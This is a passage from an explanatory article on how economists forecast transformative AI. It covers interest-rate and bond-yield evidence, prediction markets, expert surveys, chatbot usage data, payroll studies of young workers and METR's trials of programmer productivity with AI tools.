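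Even so, in the default scenario world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, according to the economics podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, whose hosts were sceptical. Epoch AI reported that the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, which is more than a fifth of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres.

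Epoch AI took this as a sign that the world could be investing far too little in AI. The gap could equally mean that GATE is too optimistic, and its method makes that likely. The model assumes a planner who invests for everyone's benefit and, in the basic version, knows in advance how much compute each step of automation will need. Real investors don't know this, and they invest for their own profit. Epoch AI offers optional settings for both problems. The model also leaves out data shortages, and its list of tasks never changes.

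Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of technology. In the model, for instance, a better chip design improves only chips made afterwards, while better software improves every chip already in use. GATE is more useful for testing whether a timeline is consistent than for producing one. If a forecast needs a certain amount of compute by 2030, the model can show what share of output people would have to invest and how much automation would have to happen first to make that affordable.

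Investment can also reveal what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026) assumed that AI companies expect their latest investments at least to break even, and calculated that AI would then have to raise productivity by a factor of roughly 2.7 in the near term. If the companies are acting sensibly, this figure is evidence about their beliefs and only indirectly about AI. But companies have overbuilt before, and a firm that fears falling behind may invest even when it expects a poor return.

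### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

Interest rates depend on everyone who saves or borrows, a much wider group than AI companies, which have a large stake in the technology. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) can therefore help forecast transformative AI.

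People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save today. People who expect to be dead have even less. In both cases they save less or borrow more, and interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. The standard equation is

r = ρ + δ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ (rho) is the pure discount rate, or people's impatience. The yearly probability of death, including extinction, is δ (delta), and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The last term, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to consume less in one year in order to consume more in another. With ρ at 1 percent and δ at zero, the equation gives:

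| σ | Real interest rate if expected growth is 2% | Real interest rate if expected growth is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% |

Economists disagree about σ, but for any of these values, rates of 1 or 2 percent are hard to reconcile with a general expectation of 10 percent growth. With σ at 1, a yearly extinction risk of 8 percent would raise the rate by 8 points, as much as a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent would. High rates would therefore show that people expected something drastic, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth would raise future profits, higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today, and extinction would wipe them out.

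To find evidence that growth affects interest rates, Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily and provide very few independent cases. Chow and colleagues also used 30 years of inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates on ordinary bonds, and found a similar relationship. Several earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship, but many of them used short-term rates, which central banks largely control.

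### What did low rates rule out?

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted their argument in January 2023, the real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4 percent, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power over half a century. Chow and colleagues argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it.

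Low interest rates are stronger evidence against near-certainty of transformative AI within a few decades than against a moderate chance of it. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses value in proportion to the probability that the payment will be worthless to its owner, because everyone is either dead or has all they could want. A 50 percent chance of this would add about 2.4 percentage points to the bond's yearly return, but a 10 percent chance would add less than 0.4 points. Ordinary events easily hide a change that small. Between March 2022 and January 2023, the ten-year real rate rose by more than 2.6 points, mainly because central banks were fighting inflation. So the rates of that period were good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was likely within a few decades, but they couldn't show whether investors put the chance at 1 percent or 10 percent.

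### Bond yields fall when new models come out

Looking at short periods around AI news removes some of the noise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies the yields, or yearly returns, on US government bonds around major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The latest version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. It tracks yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, and compares their movements with those around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates.

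If each new model made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and they stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some people had already seen the models. If releases had no effect, random dates would produce a movement this large about 4 percent of the time when measured over 15 days on either side, and 13 percent of the time over 30 days. The longer window lets in more unrelated news. The first version of the study had found the same pattern in 15 releases. (MIT Sloan reported that bond prices fell, but falling yields mean that prices rose.)

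Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The predicted date of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases when the date moved earlier. Dropping any one release made little difference, but dropping two or three sometimes made the result statistically insignificant. Shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, mostly moved no more than on random dates, which is odd if these releases changed what investors believed about AI.

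Under the simple theory, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that each release would have cut expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30. Three years of rapid AI progress are unlikely to have made investors so much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi consider the theory's assumptions implausible.

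### Who gets the gains?

A more likely explanation is that AI's gains would go to some people and not others. The equation uses the consumption growth of people who buy bonds, which may differ from that of the whole economy. Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI enriches people who own shares and lowers the wages of those who rely on safe bonds. The bondholders save more because they expect to be poorer, so interest rates fall even though total growth rises. In Ricardo Caballero's more optimistic model, AI makes wealthy people wealthier and they save much of the gain, partly by buying bonds.

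Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This may fit the explanation above, since open models could spread the gains more widely, but the comparison doesn't prove that this is why yields moved differently.

Faster growth from AI could also lower Treasury yields by improving the government's finances. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the fundamental value of US government debt, because a larger economy pays more tax. If investors fully accounted for this, yields would fall by about 0.7 points. With an extra 0.5 points of growth, federal debt would reach about 124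 percent of GDP by 2055 instead of 172 percent. If AI releases made the debt safer, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

All these explanations weaken the argument from low interest rates. If AI can lower rates while raising growth, low rates don't show that investors expect slow progress. Falling yields don't show that investors expect transformative AI soon either, since modest productivity gains could also lower yields through their effect on the government's finances.

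### Could investors simply be wrong?

Bond prices can reflect informed views about AI timelines even though most bond traders have never studied them, because a few who know better can make money by betting against the rest. If the real yield on a 30-year bond with a single payment rose from 2 to 5 percent, the price would fall by 58 percent, and someone who had bet against the bond would profit. They would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, without having to wait for transformative AI.

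The bet is harder in practice. It could lose money for years before other investors agreed, and a fund manager's clients might leave before then. If markets recognised the danger only shortly before a catastrophe, the winner would have no time to spend the money. If AI instead made everyone rich, the winnings would matter little. Each of these problems discourages the traders who would correct the price, so interest rates could largely fail to reflect the views of a well-informed minority.

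New goods, which complicated Trammell's argument about growth and safety, also complicate the link between expected growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth is not a single thing. If AI produced a treatment that added 20 healthy years to a person's life, for example, people might save as much as they could to afford it. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues list models with new goods among those in which faster expected growth needn't raise real rates.

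Interest rates are still useful to forecasters despite these objections, although low rates are much less informative than a large rise would be. A rise of several points in long-term real rates, without a matching change in inflation, government borrowing or central bank policy, would strongly suggest that many investors had come to expect something drastic.

### The case for prediction markets

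An interest rate reflects beliefs about growth, extinction, inequality and government debt together, but a prediction market could measure them separately. Traders would buy contracts that pay $1 if a specific event happens, such as US productivity growing by more than 4 percent in 2029, and the price would be a rough estimate of its probability. Contracts on wages, output and data-centre spending could indicate whether traders expected fast growth that didn't benefit workers, which bond yields can't show.

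Existing forecasts concentrate on what AI will be able to do. In June 2026, the Metaculus question on general AI that Andrews and Farboodi used had more than 1,900 participants, while a question on when world output would grow by more than 30 percent in a year had 144. Capability questions can also become uninformative. By autumn 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95 percent, so later news could hardly move the forecast. Because Metaculus is not a market, its forecasters also don't lose money when they are wrong.

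Long-term contracts also tie up traders' money, which lowers their prices. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $1 in 14 years is worth about 58 cents today. A trader who thought an event in 2040 had a 50 percent chance would pay only 29 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, so the price would make the event look much less likely than the trader believed. Paying interest on traders' deposits would fix this. So would contracts on the next year or two, which could still help with longer timelines if they covered early signs such as AI companies' revenue or the share of GDP going into data centres. No contract can price extinction properly, because traders could not collect if it happened.

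## Do economists forecast AI's effects differently from AI researchers?

Surveys can also separate people's expectations about growth, jobs and inequality. Halperin, Trammell and 13 colleagues, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, ran a detailed survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Economists and AI specialists gave similar odds of rapid AI progress by 2030, but differed more over how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

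### Who took part

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed the survey. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The AI specialists were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers at think tanks, so only about half of them fit the usual press description, "AI researchers".

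The economists were also unrepresentative of their profession, since nearly all had been chosen for their work on AI, growth or technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper calls them leading economists, but only two of the 69 came from the group that included Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists invited, 3 percent finished the survey, which took about eight hours and paid $100 an hour. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent but couldn't adjust for interest in AI. Economists willing to spend a day on the subject may expect more from AI than those who ignored the invitation.

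Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

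AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use AI. Participants forecast the US economy under each scenario and gave an overall forecast.

### What each group expects

The table shows average probabilities in the first row and median forecasts in the others. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before each date. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The richest tenth of households held 71.2 percent of wealth in 2023.

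| Forecast | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth to 2050, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth to 2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
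| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth in 2050, overall | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth in 2050, rapid scenario | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The economists' median forecast in the survey for growth in 2050 under rapid progress is 3.5 percent. Some accounts of the survey instead give "around 4%", a figure from the paper's abstract that combines economists with AI specialists.

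An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year, the economists' median forecast, doubles in 20 years. At 5.3 percent, the AI specialists' median, it doubles in a little over 13. The forecasts also differed in spread. A quarter of the AI specialists expected growth of 10 percent or more, while three-quarters of the economists expected 4.5 percent or less. But the size of the gap between the medians is uncertain, because only 47 specialists answered this question and their median could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.5 to 7 percent. The range for the economists' median is 3 to 4 percent.

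No group's median forecast came near explosive growth, even for a world in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may also have drawn forecasts towards past growth rates by displaying them prominently.

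Even so, these economists were more optimistic than most official forecasters. Their overall forecast for the late 2040s was 2.5 percent, while the two long-range projections that Karger and colleagues found were 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

The AI specialists expected faster growth than the economists did, but less benefit for the typical family. Under rapid progress, their median forecast for 2050 was that workers would receive 40 percent of national income, compared with 45 percent in the economists' forecast and about 55 percent today. They forecast a median household income of $95,000 after inflation, while the economists forecast $100,000.

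Respondents' forecasts also predicted their policy views poorly. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, yet only 14 percent supported it. The public made similar economic forecasts, but 57 percent supported the guarantee.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in forecasts by source. About 80 percent of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2050 came from each person's own uncertainty. The remaining 20 percent came from disagreement between economists, almost all of it about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Disagreement over the probability of rapid AI progress contributed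 only 0.3 percent of the total. The result was similar when they included the AI specialists.

That calculation covers differences between individuals, but the survey's other figures allow a rough estimate of the gap between the two groups. Weighting each group's median growth forecasts for 2050 by its average scenario probabilities gives 2.6 percent for economists and 3.7 percent for AI specialists. If the economists adopted the specialists' probabilities and kept their own growth forecasts, their figure would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points. On this measure, beliefs about AI progress before 2030 explain less than 4 percent of the gap. (Averaging medians is imprecise, and the specialists' own overall forecast was 3.0 percent, not 3.7.)

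This doesn't refute Cunningham, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Suppose two people accept the rapid scenario, but one thinks AI will stop improving in 2031 and the other expects 20 more years of progress. They will disagree about growth in 2050 even if they share an economic theory, and the calculation will count this as a disagreement about economics. The AI specialists' answers suggest that something like this happened. Even in the slow scenario, where AI is only an assistant in 2030, they expected growth of 2.6 percent in 2050, while the economists expected 2.0 percent.

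The forecasts for 2030 avoid most of this problem, and they also show far more disagreement about the economy than about AI. But they cover growth from 2025 to 2029, so AI that reached the rapid scenario only in 2030 would have had little time to affect that growth. To separate the two sources of disagreement properly, a survey would have to specify what AI can do in the 2040s and then ask about growth.

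Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one person may imagine AI that barely qualifies and another something far more powerful. They think this had little effect, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

### How do computer scientists compare?

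A second survey allows a more direct comparison between the two professions. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, which it launched in June 2025 and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds. In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey, with 54 economists and 51 computer scientists taking part:

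| Median answer | Economists | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 20% | 15% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid scenario | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Growth to 2050, rapid scenario | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55% | 50% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth in 2050, rapid scenario | 80% | 84.7% |

The economists thought rapid progress slightly more likely than the computer scientists did, but expected it to change the economy less. This is good evidence against the idea that economists who study AI forecast modest effects because they underrate the technology. The computer scientists' higher forecasts might reflect a better sense of what such systems could do, or less familiarity with how slowly businesses change. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

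The median economist on the panel also gave rapid progress twice the probability that the median economist in the main survey did. Some of this gap may be due to new AI models, since the panel answered later than many participants in the main survey, but the two samples also differed.

### Other surveys of economists

The University of Chicago asks a panel of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about policy and the economy. According to The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times, 11 percent agreed that AI would substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade. The other 89 percent did not necessarily rule this out, since panel members can also say they are uncertain.

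The question could also miss much of the harm to workers, because people who give up looking for a job no longer count as unemployed. In the main survey's rapid scenario, economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050, but they also expected labor force participation to fall to 55 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs. An economist could therefore reject the Chicago statement and still expect AI to put millions of people out of work.

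The Financial Times questioned 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States for a more recent poll, which the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported on in October 2026. Some 54 percent expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years. The poll also found overall that economists did not expect this to cause mass unemployment. The answers are hard to compare with numerical forecasts because "significantly" could mean half a percentage point to one economist and five points to another.

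### Forecasts of AI progress

In a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for when AI would outperform people at all tasks. The survey covered only AI researchers, so it doesn't show whether economists expect this earlier or later.

The Forecasting Research Institute also worked with METR to ask whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports the answers of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent for the specialists and 8 percent for the superforecasters.

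When the groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their median forecasts were close, at 20.5 and 18 percent. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed their forecasts much less, partly because many already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

The specialists and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of covid-19 and a doubling of world energy use within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even under the assumption that AI progress became three or ten times faster. The superforecasters doubted that faster AI progress could overcome physical obstacles so quickly, and they expected people to intervene.

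Because there were only 18 participants, the numbers deserve little weight. The pattern is more informative because it resembles the economic survey, in which people with similar views of AI progress disagreed about its effects. It also suggests that people other than economists doubt AI's effects will be drastic.

### Who has been more accurate?

Most forecasts that people can already check are about AI's abilities, and some have been too cautious. In mid-January, a METR forecaster published predictions for 2026. By February, those about software engineering already seemed "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*.

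That example doesn't compare economists with other groups, and it doesn't test forecasts of growth or employment. A survey by the website AI Digest, which asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, has the same limitation. About half of the survey covered benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered subjects such as cyberattacks, company revenue and public opinion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Someone could predict all of these well and still misjudge how quickly AI would raise national output.

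Superforecasters have the best general forecasting record, but they earned it mainly on geopolitical questions. That experience may have taught them to respect trends, which is useful while the trends hold. Their record is weak evidence of how well they can forecast the effects of AI, which might break historical trends.

Economic results in 2030 won't show whose forecasts are better either, because all four groups in the main survey expected nearly the same average growth, 2.4 or 2.5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel is more likely to, because it asks economists and computer scientists the same questions, some of which will resolve within a few years. Scoring the two professions separately on those questions would show whether either has better judgment about AI, but it wouldn't yet test their forecasts of growth in the 2040s, where they differ most.

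## What have economists measured about AI at work?

Economists can already study how people use AI at work, whom employers hire, and how AI affects programmers' speed. AI companies hold most of the data on use. The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records, and METR has tested programmers directly.

### What people use chatbots for

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude. Anthropic can't see a user's occupation, so it works from the content of conversations:

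1. It draws a sample of conversations.
2. Claude answers the same set of questions about each one, as Anthropic explains, such as whether it concerns work, coursework or personal life.
3. Claude matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do.
4. Claude also labels the conversation as automation, if the user hands over the task, or augmentation, if the two work on it together.
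5. Anthropic adds up the tasks that belong to each occupation.

A request to repair a web page would therefore count as a web developer's task, even if it came from a dentist.

In its January report, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks, but the ten most common, mostly coding, made up 24 percent of conversations. Its June report (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the way people delegate depends heavily on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in Anthropic's chat and office products, but only one instruction in Claude Code, its programming tool.

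The main weakness of this method is that a task is weak evidence of the user's occupation. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks made up 4 percent of sessions. Claude's users are also unusual, since about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

OpenAI's data are very different. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) also used software to sort conversations by topic, with a sample that OpenAI puts at 1.5 million. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of them. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. According to National Review's account of the paper, writing made up 40 percent of work messages, and in about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked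 ChatGPT to change their own text. Only 4.2 percent of messages concerned programming. The study covers the consumer product up to July 2025, so it offers little evidence about companies that build AI into their own software.

The Economist complained, in the article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, that Anthropic's index is "not really an index but a random collection of data". The first half of the complaint is fair. A consumer price index follows the same basket of goods, so a change in it means a change in prices. Anthropic's sample changes with its customers and products, so a rise in coding could just mean that more programmers signed up. The index also leaves out the work people do without Claude, so it can't show what share of an occupation's work AI has taken over.

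AI usage data show what people try to delegate to AI long before national statistics could. Researchers studying jobs have also found the data's labels for automation and augmentation useful.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's economists have also modelled how AI might affect the economy in future. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), users of the model choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task, and how often it replaces people instead of helping them. The model calculates output, wages and unemployment, allowing for the time displaced workers need to find jobs in other occupations. "Cognitive" jobs in the table are those in management, the professions, sales and offices. The figures for cognitive employment, and for unemployment in the extreme scenario, come from Axios' *New research sketches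 out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | About 4% fewer people in cognitive jobs |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Over 20% fewer people in cognitive jobs, and unemployment near 12% |

In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34 percent higher. The 34 percent figure depends on the assumption that robots make no rapid progress before 2030.

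These are calculations from assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. They also asked 10,980 American adults for their assumptions, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. Those answers show what the public expects and aren't evidence of what AI will do. The model leaves out recessions and catastrophic risks, and it can't produce explosive growth. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, partly because physical tasks still slow research down.

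Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Weak effects on jobs in 2026 are therefore compatible with all three.

### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most discussed evidence that AI affects jobs. The economists used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks.

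Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if employment had grown as it did in the other jobs, so the gap was 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

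Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. They didn't dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly diverged. Using Anthropic's labels for kinds of AI use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers' employment fell behind in occupations where people used Claude for automation, but not where they used it mainly for augmentation.

The decline may have begun too early for AI to have caused it. The Economist pointed out that blaming AI means believing firms turned away from young workers as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when it was nowhere near good enough to replace them. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also call this explanation flawed. Interest rates had started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and young people's jobs in exposed occupations had been losing ground since mid-2020.

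Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the earlier decline reversed a boom. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and by November 2022 that gain had gone. If the decline had only reversed the boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. This answers the claim that nothing new happened after 2022. It doesn't show that AI caused the decline in 2023, when the available models could do far less than those of 2026, so the later part of the decline is easier to attribute to AI.

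Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. This table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25:

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
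| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Remote work could hurt beginners if it makes them harder to train. It explains little of the gap here, but Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more. The interest-rate test also has a weakness, because its measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

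Holding education constant narrows the gap the most, but it is unclear how to interpret this. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller gap is the better estimate. But AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so holding education constant may remove part of AI's effect.

A bigger reason for doubt is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the new results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to recent changes in how the survey is weighted. They present their findings as early indicators and say they can't establish how much AI contributed.

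Federal Reserve economists are similarly cautious about AI's effect on the whole economy. In their 2026 staff paper, Carollo and colleagues found some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but small and mixed effects on the labour market overall. American productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Carollo and colleagues still expect large effects eventually. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, with small net effects on employment. The productivity gains that executives perceived from AI were larger than those measured at their firms.

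### Does AI make programmers faster?

METR found a similar gap between belief and measurement in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they already knew. Each programmer listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one, so that the results wouldn't be skewed by programmers choosing AI for the tasks it suits.

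The programmers in the trial took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, but thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time. The economist Anders Humlum told Fortune that many real tasks are harder than typing a request into ChatGPT. However, the trial covered a small group of people working on familiar projects, where they needed help least, and the tools soon improved.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, which ran into a new difficulty. As METR (2026) explained, many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks for which AI helped most, and METR thinks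 its estimates are probably too low. The table sets them beside two other METR studies:

| Evidence | Participants | Period | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 programmers | Early 2025 | 19% more time (range: 2% to 39% more) |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | Late 2025 | 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) |
| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | Late 2025 | 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more) |
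| Records of work with Claude Code | 7 METR staff | January 2026 | Tasks done 1.5 to 13 times faster |
| Survey | 349 technical workers | Early 2026 | Work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much |

The results in the fourth row cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI. METR (2026) treated these results as a soft upper limit and estimated that the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

METR (2026) surveyed people about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but three questions about value gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours a week on ordinary work and four hours using AI to build charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 76 hours without AI, so she is 1.9 times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much to her project as six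 hours of ordinary work, she has produced just 5 percent more value than she would have in 40 hours of ordinary work.

This substitution is one reason why surveys give higher figures than trials. Another is that survey respondents have to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, and the first trial showed how badly people can misjudge this. Most trials also tested older AI systems than the recent surveys cover, so some of the difference may reflect real progress in AI.

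The survey also probably attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. The true gain could plausibly be somewhat below the reported range, but none of these studies can establish that.

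### More code, but how much more software?

Anthropic's own figures show that the amount of code engineers write can grow much faster than their output. According to its stock market filing, described by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet Anthropic's staff had estimated that their own productivity rose only about fourfold. The two figures cover different periods, but it's unlikely that each engineer now finishes 45 times as much useful software.

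Code is one input to software. AI may write 500 lines where a person would have written 100, or add tests and documentation that a person would have skipped. Some of the code goes into small tools nobody would have paid a programmer to build. Someone still has to decide what to make, check that it works and get other teams to adopt it, which limits how many projects are finished, however fast the coding gets.

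*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck. By August 2026, the AI agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour of human work. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent around 80 percent of session time waiting for a person, and the share of sessions used to set up and supervise AI rose from 10 to 22 percent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

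Other results at Anthropic did improve. Its sales staff closed more deals, its lawyers processed more contracts, and individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. But these employees weren't in a randomised trial, and a salesperson at a fast-growing company might have closed more deals anyway.

### Which results matter for takeoff?

Evidence from technical workers is the most relevant, because estimates of self-sustaining acceleration depend on how much AI speeds up research. If staff at AI companies gained 1.4- to 2-fold from AI, like METR's respondents, instead of fourfold, the central estimate by Cunningham and colleagues would fall from 0.56 to between 0.14 and 0.28, further below the threshold of one. However, over a third of METR's respondents were academics or doctoral students, and AI companies may get more from their own models.

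In Anthropic's study of its workforce, agents spent most of their time waiting for people, which suggests that human labour still limits AI research. A fall in that waiting time would be an early sign of change. The study also found that the company was giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior staff, down from 27 to 9 percent according to Business Today. AI may have been replacing beginners, or the growing company may have needed more experienced people to supervise agents.

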